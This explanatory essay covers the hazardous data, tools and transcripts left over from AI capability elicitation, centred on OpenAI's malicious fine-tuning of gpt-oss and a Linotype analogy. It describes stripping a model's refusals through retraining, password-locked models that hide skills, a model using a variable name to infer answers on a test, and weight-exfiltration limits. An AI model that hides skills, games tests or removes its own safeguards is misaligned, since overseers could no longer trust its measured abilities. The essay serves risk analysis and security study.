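# Hazardous datasets, tools and outputs left over from AI capability elicitation

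## What does capability elicitation leave behind besides a model?

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to perform as well as it can on a task, by training it, giving it tools, prompting it carefully or letting it use more computation. Testers do this mainly to find out how dangerous a model could be if misused, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks that rely on such tests. Some elicitation methods are simple. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists methods such as improving prompts, giving the model access to a command line or the internet, and sampling many answers to keep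 the best one. More ambitiously, testers can retrain the model on the dangerous subject itself, as OpenAI did with its model gpt-oss.

Capability elicitation produces an altered model, and most of the attention goes to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever has them run and retrain it. Elicitation also leaves byproducts, meaning anything other than weights that it creates and that still exists when the test is over, such as data, software and records. Toby Shevlane and other AI researchers warned in 2023 that such material could itself be hazardous. Whether it could be more hazardous than the model depends first on what it consists of.

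Describing a dangerous example well would itself be a risk, so this section uses a harmless one, the Linotype. This machine cast newspaper type in hot metal, one line at a time, for most of the twentieth century, and few people can still repair one. Suppose a museum wants to know whether a language model could guide a volunteer, step by step, through getting a seized Linotype working again.

### Why testers elicit

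If the museum asks the model how to free the machine and gets a vague answer, it has learned how that model responds to that prompt, but little about what a determined person could get out of it. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gave several reasons in its elicitation guidelines for measuring a model with enhancements as well as without them. Someone may fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrower set of data) if the developer publishes the weights, a thief takes them or an employee has access. Even without fine-tuning, many users will try many prompts and tools. An outside evaluator may also suspect that the developer has tuned the model to fail the test's specific tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability.

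Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score on a dangerous test may reflect that training rather than a lack of ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's flagship model, scored 63.33% on 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge relevant to biological threats. The score rises to 90.00% if every refusal and deliberately incomplete answer counts as correct. OpenAI's warning line for this test is 80%, the experts' consensus score, so how those 16 or so answers are scored determines whether Astra falls above or below it. The true figure presumably lies in between, since Astra would get some of those questions wrong if it tried to answer them.

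Refusals do not always hide much of a model's capability. OpenAI tested the ordinary version of Astra and a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, on predicting how small changes to a human protein affect its function. The helpful-only version scored 0.35, and the ordinary version scored 0.40.

Tools and effort account for much of the rest. Researchers at the AI Security Institute cite evidence that elicitation can improve performance by as much as increasing training computation five- to twentyfold would. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that test language models, cites work by METR on certain multi-step tasks in which elicitation mattered much more than the model version. The audit also found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models state whether the testers had switched reasoning on. Without that information, a published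 finding that "AI" cannot do something is hard to interpret.

OpenAI treats even its own results as a lower bound, because more training, longer runs or different software might bring out more capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, testers usually aim to match what the relevant adversaries could realistically manage with their money and skill, and leave a margin because techniques improve after a model's release. This requires testers to judge the adversaries as well as the model, and it pushes those who worry about well-funded adversaries towards training.

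### Two ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate prepared answers. Somebody prepares a file of questions, each with a good answer, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to raise *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability that the model produces the answer *y*, word by word, when given the question *x*. The method therefore needs expert demonstrations, which are worked answers written by a specialist, but it may not need many. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the skill without the password. A small number of high-quality demonstrations was often enough, even when they came from a restricted part of the subject. Those models already had the skill, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a handful of examples could teach a model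 something it cannot do at all.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, a grader scores each one, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to raise the average score, making high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes this method for a service that the company is now winding down. Developers don't have to write full example answers, but they do have to build the grader. In OpenAI's version, the grader returns a number from 0 to 1, with partial credit where it helps, and may compare two strings, run code or ask another model for a score. The method therefore needs graded tasks, which are tasks with an automatic way to score answers that can be used to train any model by reinforcement learning. These tasks can also reveal the correct answers. In Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)*,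 each training item ends in a reference answer, where a supervised example would have the assistant's full reply, so the item contains the answer but not the working.

The password experiments suggest when testers would use each method. Training on good demonstrations worked well where they existed. Where people had no demonstrations but could judge an answer, reinforcement learning often recovered the hidden skill too, though somewhat less reliably. A large effort may well use both methods and so accumulate both kinds of material.

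### From the choice of threat to the report

Testers start with a threat and review past cases with specialists to find the bottleneck, the step at which most people would get stuck. Two retired mechanics tell the museum that volunteers can follow the Linotype manual well enough but fail at the fine adjustments, which nobody ever wrote down properly. This stage leaves behind a short memorandum, which both the museum and the mechanics keep. The table below omits it because the graded tasks soon contain the same information in a more usable form.

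Next the museum pays the mechanics to write demonstrations. Each one describes a fault, such as molten metal squirting out around the mould, and gives the whole diagnosis, including the wrong guesses worth ruling out. Sixty of these make a text file small enough to email. The mechanics have their own drafts, while the museum and any contractor who recruited the mechanics have the full set.

OpenAI gathered similar material for its biology tests. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that are not available online. They then wrote three questions about each procedure by introducing an error and describing the resulting failure. OpenAI uses these 156 questions to test models, not to train them. But a demonstration contains much the same information (a procedure, a fault and its remedy), and whether such material serves for testing or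 training depends largely on how its holder uses it.

Mechanics are slow and expensive, so the museum has a model write more training examples, known as synthetic examples. *The Training Grounds* (2026), a personal blog's survey of training environments, describes some of the methods. One starts from the desired output and works backwards to a question that would produce it. For example, the museum could give the model a page of an old parts catalogue and have it write a fault report that the page answers. Another method links facts in a network and generates questions that take several steps to answer. These methods might turn sixty demonstrations into six thousand examples of uneven quality, stored in a file on the museum's servers. If the museum rents the model from a company over the internet, that company may also have a copy.

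Graded tasks take more work to build. The AI Security Institute found automatic scoring easy for multiple-choice questions and hard for open-ended ones, which have many valid answers but give a much more complete picture of a model. The museum's programmers write some of each, then build something better, a simulated Linotype that either casts a clean line or jams. The AI industry calls this kind of task an environment. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an enthusiastic page from an investor, describes an environment as the task, the software through which the model acts, and the scoring rules. It lists testing, reinforcement learning, generating synthetic data and distillation (training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model) as uses for the same environment.

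Outside firms build many environments, so more than one party tends to have them. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis says a replica website for training agents costs about $20,000, and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds, paying once for each and reusing it for later models. *The Training Grounds* describes a system in which coding agents write environments for an average of about $4 each. These cheaper environments are unlikely to be as good. People in the business told the research group Epoch AI that models find ways to cheat graders, and that preventing this takes many rounds of revision. METR openly shares its suite of graded tasks, some of which take experienced people up to a week, along with the tools for running them. METR notes that these tasks are not closely tied to particular threats, which makes open release easier to defend.

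Training then turns all this material into new weights. Testers often reserve the resulting models for assessment, and the Frontier Model Forum considers it good practice to maintain versions that seldom refuse, sometimes with extra training in the capability of concern. Because these are models, they fall outside the definition of a byproduct, but the demonstrations, examples and tasks used to train them still exist, unchanged, after training.

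The trained model also needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a way to work through many steps. METR's minimum for a scaffold is step-by-step reasoning, a command line whose output the model receives, and some way to manage tasks too long for the model to take in at once. The museum's scaffold searches the scanned manuals, operates the simulator and records the repairs already tried. The museum's engineers write it as ordinary source code, usually building on components that anyone can download, and store it in their repository.

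Testers run the model on every task many times, and each run leaves a transcript, the full record of prompts, reasoning, tool use and results. They need these transcripts to tell a lack of skill from a silly mistake. Under METR's guidelines, testers practise on one set of tasks, sort the failures, and fix the easy ones (refusals, formatting errors, a crashed tool) before and even during the final test on another set. An outside reviewer can then read the transcripts to check that the testers followed the procedure, in which case a second organisation sees them. When METR published the guidelines, it said it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. Transcripts also reveal things that scores miss, and from them OpenAI discovered that some interim versions of Astra had used a variable's name to infer how many correct answers each problem in a protein test had. Transcripts may also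 end up in training data, since SemiAnalysis reports that laboratories keep logs from earlier runs and use them in later training.

Some runs leave behind a finished output as well as a record. A finished output is a product that works without the model. For example, a model might draw a correct replacement for a worn Linotype cam that no one has manufactured in decades, and any machine shop could then cut the part using the drawing alone. OpenAI's cybersecurity testing produced a real example. While working on recently disclosed software flaws, Astra found and used two others that nobody had known about. OpenAI is reporting both to the software's maintainers, but until they fix the flaws, knowledge of them is useful even to attackers who have never used Astra.

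Grading comes next. It adds little text, but it lets the museum pick out, from ten thousand transcripts of mixed worth, the two hundred in which the machine ran. Each successful transcript is very nearly a demonstration. The final report draws on all this material. Such reports commonly cover what the model did, how the testers chose their thresholds and where the test may have fallen short. METR would also include a written explanation of each run that scored below the best. The museum keeps the detailed version and may publish a shorter one.

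The kinds of byproduct vary by effort. Testers who only prompt a model and give it tools don't need demonstrations, but they still produce scaffolds and transcripts. An effort that continues through training, like the museum's, leaves six kinds.

| Kind | In the Linotype example | Who makes it | Usual form | Who ordinarily has a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | A mechanic's worked diagnosis of a metal leak | Specialists, often through a contractor | Text file of questions and full answers | The specialists, the contractor, the testers |
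| Synthetic examples | Thousands of invented fault reports with answers | A model, under the testers' direction | Large data file | The testers; perhaps the company that hosts the model |
| Graded tasks | A simulated machine that casts a clean line or jams | Testers, specialists, outside vendors | Task descriptions, answer keys, scoring code | The testers and the vendor; anyone, if the maker publishes them |
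| Scaffolds | Software that searches manuals and operates the simulator | Engineers on the testing team | Source code | The testers; anyone, for the public components |
| Transcripts | The full log of each attempted repair | The scaffold, automatically, during runs | Log files, with scores attached after grading | The testers, any outside reviewer, perhaps the host |
| Finished outputs | A correct drawing of a replacement cam | The model, during a run | Whatever the task calls for: a drawing, a program, a document | The testers, and whoever receives it from them |

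## What did OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss produce?

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight language models that anyone can download, run and retrain. Before the release, some of its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They list their training materials by name or type, so readers can work out much of what the test left behind besides the retrained weights.

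Developers of open-weight models have a particular reason to run a worst-case test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people can remove safeguards much more easily from an open-weight model than from a closed one, which users reach only through the developer's service. OpenAI also cannot add new protections or revoke access once the weights are out, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that refusal rates measure the model as released, while a determined attacker would retrain it first.

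### The attacker OpenAI imagined

The imagined attacker understands machine learning, has good software for reinforcement learning and can collect data on the dangerous subject. They can also spend a seven-figure US dollar sum on computing. They can't build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch, which took OpenAI 2.1 million hours of processing on Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI was generous to this attacker in using its own most effective internal training methods.

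METR (2025), which reviewed the method before the release, points out a case that the test did not cover. A biology start-up might heavily retrain the model for its own legitimate purposes and then publish the new weights, which someone else could build on.

OpenAI tested whether its attacker could push the model to "High", a level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The researchers also tested hacking but left out AI self-improvement, the third risk the framework tracks, because they thought the model was far from High there and that a little extra training would not change this.

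### What went into the training

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero without damaging its general abilities. They then gave it a web browser and trained it in biology on materials from several sources.

Part of the mixture came from public benchmarks, fixed sets of questions for comparing models. OpenAI used the biology questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. It also used BioLP-bench, a test of how well models understand laboratory protocols (written instructions for an experiment), and one part of LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills.

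These benchmarks were written to measure models. WMDP was also meant to help developers remove hazardous knowledge from models, but OpenAI used the same questions to train a model to have more of it. A multiple-choice question with an answer key is already a graded task, so any benchmark published with its answers can be used as a training set with hardly any changes.

A benchmark loses much of its value as a test once a model has trained on it. OpenAI trained on one part of LAB-Bench and tested on another, ProtocolQA, in which the model has to find what went wrong in a protocol. For hacking, it left out the retrained model's scores on the high school and collegiate challenges, because the model had trained on them, and kept the professional challenges for the final test. Reusing tests as training data creates a need for new tests, which also become byproducts.

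The rest of the biology mixture came from OpenAI. It included multiple-choice questions on organic chemistry and a set about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. OpenAI made the tacit knowledge set with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. Web-browsing data came from the training of Deep Research, an OpenAI research tool.

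For protocol debugging, the researchers took existing protocols from the internet, had OpenAI's o3 model plant errors in them, and trained gpt-oss-120b to find the errors. They chose this skill because it was the one where the model lagged furthest behind human experts in early experiments.

In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues give one reason to treat their result as an upper bound on the help a novice could get from the model: building some of these datasets probably takes more expertise than a novice has. A novice who obtained the finished datasets would not need that expertise, which is a reason to consider the files separately from the weights.

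For hacking, OpenAI used 264 challenges from "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately flawed software to retrieve a hidden string of text. These challenges are easy to grade because the model either finds the string or doesn't. The model also had a browser, so to prevent cheating the researchers asked o3 to list every website with solutions or source code for the challenges, repeated this a few times to catch any it had missed, and blocked the sites. The list is also a small byproduct of the test. It shows where to find the answers, but it is harmless because people solve these puzzles for sport.

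The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning for hacking. They ran an internal model, a precursor of o3, on some of the challenges and trained gpt-oss-120b to imitate only the successful attempts. Training one model on another's transcripts is a form of distillation. The museum in the previous section could have done the same with the two hundred transcripts in which its Linotype ran.

| Material | Kind | Where it came from | Use in the test |
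|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from WMDP, GPQA, LAB-Bench and BioLP-bench | Graded tasks | Public benchmarks | Training in biology |
| Biology and chemistry sets, including one on tacit knowledge | Questions with answers and other training data | OpenAI, in one case with Gryphon Scientific | Training in biology |
| Protocols with planted errors | Synthetic examples | Protocols from the internet, altered by o3 | Training in protocol debugging |
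| Web-browsing data | Training data for using a tool | OpenAI's Deep Research | Training in online research |
| 264 hacking challenges | Graded tasks | Public competitions and similar sources | Training in hacking |
| Successful attempts at hacking challenges | Transcripts | A precursor of o3 | Supervised fine-tuning in hacking |
| 52 unpublished protocols with 156 questions | Graded tasks | Scientists with doctorates | Testing only |

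The assembled mixture, the planted errors, the filtered transcripts and the new test questions are byproducts of this test, but strictly speaking the public benchmarks are not, because they existed before it.

### How much more capable the model became

The retrained model improved the most in biology. OpenAI ran four outside tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology. On average, the model did about as well as o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 (a rival open-weight model) with browsing. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and trailed it on the other three.

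How the retrained model compares with human experts depends on the test. On OpenAI's test that asks for long answers about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the retrained model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the retrained model scored between a strong individual expert (63%) and the experts' consensus answer (80%).

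The model did worse at finding faults in protocols. On ProtocolQA, it scored below both the median expert (42%) and OpenAI's main expert baseline (54%). It also scored below the 36.4% threshold on TroubleshootingBench, the test built from the 52 unpublished protocols. It fell short on both tests even though OpenAI had made training data specifically for this skill.

OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get out of them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this, and that most of their tests are harmless stand-ins for the steps they worry about. Picking the right answer to a question about a failed experiment doesn't show that a model could guide a beginner through one.

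The training improved hacking very little. The retrained model did slightly better on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored 3 points below o3. No model could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided, and OpenAI's two accounts differ on whether any model completed one with hints. Imitating the successful transcripts did not help, even after gpt-oss-120b reworded them in its own style. A scaffold that proposed several next steps and let the model choose the best one gave minor gains, and none of the extra methods added more than four percentage points.

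Wallace and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals did not improve its performance, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Its mistakes were mostly general, such as mishandling its tools, wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. More examples of hacking would not obviously fix these mistakes.

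They also estimated how much repeated attempts could improve the model's chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that fails once tends to fail the same way again, so they replaced the exponent *k* with *k*^*α*, estimating *α* from the data. The fitted curve reaches 75% on the professional challenges after 367 attempts. Someone searching public source code for flaws on their own machines might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live system would risk being noticed.

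Repeated runs also add to the byproducts. OpenAI ran each hacking challenge 16 times, and its full test set has more than 100 challenges, so testing a model on the full set produced more than 1,600 transcripts.

The biology datasets do not look like the main source of danger in this experiment, at least for this model. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the model no longer refusing requests and to the browser, which leaves a modest share for the specialised biology data. OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's original training, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose training had no such cut.

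The experiment was run in mid-2025, however, and o3 is no longer a demanding comparison. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that it exceeded every expert score on the group's fixed question sets. By July, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A more capable model might gain more from the same files than gpt-oss-120b did.

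### What METR asked for

OpenAI invited three outside reviewers to criticise the method before the release: METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini after OpenAI had put it through malicious fine-tuning. The project had therefore produced at least one other dangerous model, with its own set of records, before it fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b. METR does not list the datasets among the things it received.

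METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine, though METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI gives only a combined total for all reviewers, 11 out of 22.

One of METR's urgent requests was for training data closer to ProtocolQA. METR had noticed that o3 already beat the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. If training could close that gap, OpenAI's judgement that the model fell short of High would be much harder to defend. OpenAI responded by adding the synthetic set of protocols with planted errors. METR had also asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI lists among its responses a new debugging test whose contents are not online, apparently TroubleshootingBench.

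METR was right to make these requests rather than accept the first result. But a reviewer who asks for fuller elicitation is often, in effect, asking for more hazardous material aimed at the skill the model lacks. In this case the review led to a new training set and, it seems, a new collection of unpublished protocols. The training set remained even though the model still fell short of the experts.

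The pressure comes mainly from recommendations to train on more data or build better tools. Several of the urgent recommendations were for clearer definitions or separate figures on refusals, which OpenAI could provide by writing or by analysing runs it already had.

Wallace and colleagues name further improvements of that kind. They describe their datasets as fairly small and incomplete, with no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They call their scaffolds basic, and suggest that the model might learn more if some of the documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training were put back. A tester who made all these improvements would end up with a collection of working attacks on real software, a better hacking scaffold and a library of texts that OpenAI had judged too hazardous to train on. Each would make the worst-case estimate more trustworthy, but I expect each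 would also be more dangerous if it leaked than anything in the 2025 mixture.

The terms of the review limited such requests because OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

### What OpenAI withheld and what became of the data

OpenAI did not release the retrained weights. Wallace and colleagues also considered whether their paper might be an information hazard, because it could teach attackers to do the same. They described the training only in general terms and judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the remaining risk. The reviewers saw more than the public did, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI had METR remove a comparison between the draft and the published paper, saying that drafts are confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change.

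All these decisions concern the weights and the description of the method. Neither OpenAI nor METR explains in the paper, the model card or the review what happened to the training data, the filtered transcripts or the records of the test runs. OpenAI may have deleted them, locked them away or used them in other projects. No one asked the reviewers to look into this. Their review covered additional tests and ways to bring out more capability, but not storage or disposal.

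TroubleshootingBench is an exception because its later use is on record. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) includes it among the tests for a newer model, so the questions were still in use ten months after the gpt-oss release. Reusing a good test is reasonable, but it has required OpenAI to keep 52 unpublished laboratory protocols where its testers can reach them.

### How much of the material was hazardous

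There is a good case that none of this matters very much. The four benchmarks and the protocols in which o3 planted errors were already public. Most of the hacking challenges came from competitions, and many had solutions online. The safety-trained model refused many questions on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, which suggests that the other three contain little that is openly malicious. Organic chemistry questions are ordinary teaching material. Stealing most of this mixture would have saved a thief some time on collecting and formatting, but the thief would still have needed computing power and skill to use it.

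This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm something adds beyond what people could already do without it. OpenAI used the same argument to defend releasing the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, as published at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, concluded in its abstract that the net new harm from the release was "limited". The argument seems right for the public part of the data.

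It is weaker for the material that OpenAI and its partners made. Gryphon Scientific helped write the long-form questions on biological threats, and each has a detailed rubric that has to describe what a correct answer contains. The tacit knowledge questions, which OpenAI has not published, cover things that OpenAI says people can learn only by doing the work or by knowing someone who has. These files are probably small next to the public material, but their makers compiled them because the information was hard to find.

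Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on marginal risk alone. If every developer compares its model only with the last one released, open models can reach a dangerous level through a series of small steps, with no single release appearing to be the cause. The same could happen with datasets, as each new test adds a few hundred expert questions to the material left over from earlier tests.

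## Why might the byproducts be more dangerous than the model?

The reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss test concentrated on what the retrained model could do. Two years earlier, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) had argued that developers must test their models for dangerous capabilities, but warned that the tests could spread those capabilities. The paper named four kinds of hazardous information, three of which are not models.

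Test results can be hazardous even without technical detail, because they show that something can be done. Shevlane and colleagues cite the saying that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. News of a new offensive capability could likewise lead states to invest in weapons or digital repression. Evaluation datasets are hazardous because others can fine-tune models on them, as OpenAI later did with the WMDP questions. Elicitation techniques, such as clever prompts, new ways of setting a task and well-chosen training data, could help someone bring out the same capabilities in similar models. Shevlane and colleagues ask for particular care with techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find.

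For the trained model, they distinguish between using off-the-shelf methods, such as ordinary fine-tuning, and doing work original enough for an academic conference to accept. They compare the original work to gain-of-function research, in which virologists give a virus new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily, to study it. They suggest that original work on models may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment.

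Shevlane and colleagues apply this comparison only to models, but virology has byproducts too. A laboratory that alters a virus ends up with the virus in a freezer and its genetic sequence in a file, and locking the freezer does not secure the file. A retrained model's training data is like the genetic sequence, since someone with the data, a suitable base model and enough computing power can repeat the training. The comparison does not hold for accidents, because a virus can infect a laboratory worker and spread by accident, whereas a leaked dataset does no harm until somebody decides to use it.

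### Types of information hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper sorts these hazards into types, several of which fit particular byproducts.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint for a weapon. The clearest case among the byproducts is a finished output such as a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). An idea hazard comes from a general idea, or proof that something works, which can be enough for a capable person to work out the rest. Even a test report that omits every method may therefore be hazardous.

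Graded tasks pose an attention hazard, which arises when someone points out an especially potent option, even one that is already public. An attacker has to search many ways of doing harm for a good one. Testers do part of that search when they find the step where most people get stuck and build tasks around it. Bostrom observes that when defenders focus more closely on their greatest vulnerabilities, their conclusions may become more useful to an adversary.

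Transcripts and scaffolds fit what Nick Bostrom calls a template hazard, the risk that someone imitates a harmful example or a rival's way of working. A transcript of a successful attempt shows the order of the steps and how to recover from a mistake. A scaffold builds a similar routine into software.

Expert demonstrations create an enemy hazard, in which information strengthens an opponent who obtains it. In Bostrom's main example, military research, a country develops a weapon, spies steal the plans, and the country later faces that weapon. Testers who pay specialists to write down unpublished know-how run the same risk, since the file would not exist if they had not commissioned it.

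A development hazard arises when progress in a field gives people in general new powers, with both good and bad consequences. It doesn't depend on there being a particular opponent. Synthetic examples could contribute to this hazard if developers mixed them into the training data of ordinary models. They fit the definition imperfectly, because it covers only true information and models get some of their examples wrong.

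Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the information's benefits may far outweigh its harms, and he warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire. His typology also includes no way to rank a hazardous file against a hazardous model.

### An argument in six premises

Shevlane and colleagues do not claim that the byproducts of a test are worse than the model. The case for that stronger claim rests on six premises:

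- Byproducts work with models other than the one under test.
- Some byproducts work with no model at all.
- Byproducts are small and easy to copy.
- Some byproducts gain value as better models appear.
- The people who hold byproducts guard them less well than weights.
- Byproducts add something that an attacker could not easily get elsewhere.

An item's danger depends on the probability *p* that it reaches someone who would misuse it and the harm *h* that it would then add. A byproduct is more dangerous than the weights when *p*₁*h*₁ > *p*₂*h*₂, where 1 is the byproduct and 2 is the weights. For example, a dataset that is ten times as likely as the weights to reach a misuser is more dangerous if it would add more than a tenth as much harm. Nobody can estimate these quantities reliably, but the formula helps to show what follows when only some of the premises hold.

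A byproduct adds almost no harm if an attacker could easily get the same thing elsewhere, even if the file is small and poorly guarded. To be more dangerous than the model, it must also be usable with a different model or without one. Otherwise it helps only someone who already has the tested model, and the main concern is theft of the weights.

A byproduct that adds something scarce and works without the tested model is a hazard in its own right, even if it is bulky and as well guarded as the weights. Deleting the weights would not remove that hazard, but this doesn't establish which of the two is more dangerous. Small size and weak protection make a leak more likely, so they can make a byproduct the greater danger even when a stolen copy would do less harm than stolen weights. If the byproduct adds nothing scarce, a leak would be harmless.

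If the premise about better models holds, a file that is less dangerous than the weights today may be more dangerous than they are in two years, when newer models have surpassed the model it was made to test. If the premise is wrong, a leak does the most harm early on, and old files need less care.

### How small the files are

Consider a set of 1,000 expert demonstrations, each 5,000 tokens long. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, often a short word or part of a longer one. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Each demonstration would therefore run to about 3,750 words, which is enough for a long and careful answer. Plain English text takes up one byte per character, so the whole set comes to:

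1,000 × 5,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 20,000,000 bytes, or 20 MB

OpenAI's gpt-oss model card lists the gpt-oss-120b checkpoint, the saved copy of the weights, at 60.8 GiB (about 65.3 GB), or roughly 3,260 times the size of the demonstrations. The 15 weight files on the model's download page add up to the same total. The page also lists a 27.9 MB file for splitting text into tokens, which is itself larger than the full set of demonstrations.

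Transcripts take up more space. OpenAI's full hacking test produced about 1,600 of them. If each is 50,000 tokens long, which is a guess, together they would take up about 320 MB, still about 200 times less than the weights.

One defence against theft depends on file size. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments where it keeps weights. Weights are so large that copying them out quickly causes unusual traffic, which security systems can block. Such limits would do little to protect a small dataset. If a limit were so strict that gpt-oss-120b's weights took a year to copy out, the 20 MB of demonstrations would take less than three hours.

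The difference in size shrinks when testers have retrained an open-weight model, because a thief can download the original and needs to steal only the changes. A common method called LoRA stores the changes as an adapter, a small set of extra weights. An adapter with 1% as many weights as gpt-oss-120b would take up about 2.3 GB at two bytes per weight, and many adapters are much smaller.

Training data can be even more compact. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, looked for the shortest program that would adapt a model to a harmless task, counting any data or weights inside the program toward its length. The shortest useful programs contained prompts, those of medium length contained training examples, and the longest contained adapters.

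### How well their holders guard them

The evidence that byproducts are less protected than model weights is mostly indirect. Anthropic said that more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4 focused on protecting its weights, including a rule that two people must authorise access to them. The research organisation RAND also built its security framework around weights, and later extended it to other secrets (RAND, 2026). The Atlantic Council (2025), a think tank, warned that policymakers risk a "lopsided" policy if they concentrate on one component at a time, at present the weights.

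These sources show what security specialists have focused on, but they don't show that any company leaves its training data exposed. Some controls meant for weights, such as limits on what software staff can run, would also protect other files on the same computers. A better reason to expect weaker protection is that more people and organizations tend to hold the byproducts, including specialists and outside vendors, and few of them are likely to have a large AI company's security budget.

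### Why a task can gain value while an exploit loses it

Supervised fine-tuning on a demonstration only pushes a model towards the expert's answer. Training on a graded task can push it further, because the grader can reward any answer that works, including one that no expert thought of.

A graded task can also become more useful for training as models improve, even if nobody changes it. Reinforcement learning depends on differences between a model's better and worse attempts, so it gets nothing from a pass-or-fail task while every attempt fails. Suppose a trainer lets a model try a task 16 times. If the attempts are independent, a weak model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has a 1 − 0.999^16 chance of at least one success, or about 1.6%, so the task is nearly useless for training it. For a stronger model that succeeds on 10% of attempts, the chance is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%, which makes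 the same task quite useful.

A task stops being useful for training once a model succeeds on every attempt, because there are again no differences between attempts to learn from. The hardest tasks therefore stay useful longest. Shevlane and colleagues recommend a wide range of difficulty so that testers can keep using an evaluation on future, more capable models. That is good advice for measuring progress, but it also keeps the tasks useful as training material for longer.

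A software exploit depends on a particular flaw. Once the maintainers fix the flaw and users install the update, the exploit stops working on their machines, and better models don't restore it. They may even shorten its life by helping defenders find the flaw sooner. The transcript of the run that found the flaw can still serve as a training example, though. Some other finished outputs also last longer than exploits. A drawing of a Linotype cam, for example, remains useful for as long as anyone runs the machine.

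The table below shows how far the premises hold for the six kinds of byproduct and for the retrained weights. The entries are judgements, and those about use with other models, or without any model, depend partly on experiments.

| Item | Works with other models | Works with no model | Small | Gains value as models improve | Weaker protection than weights | Hard to get elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
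| Demonstrations | Yes | Partly, because people can read them | Yes | Somewhat, until models match the experts | Probably | Often |
| Synthetic examples | Yes | Hardly | Yes | No, because newer models write better ones | Probably | Seldom |
| Graded tasks | Yes | Only the answer keys | Usually | Yes, until models always succeed | Probably, and some are public | If specialists wrote them |
| Scaffolds | Usually | Hardly | Yes | Unclear, because stronger models may need less help | Probably | Seldom |
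| Transcripts | Yes, as training data | Partly, because people can follow them | Usually | Somewhat, until models do better unaided | Probably | If the run achieved something new |
| Finished outputs | No model needed | Yes | Usually | No | Varies | If the output is new |
| Retrained weights | Only through distillation | No | No, except as an adapter | No | Does not apply | If the model is ahead of open ones |

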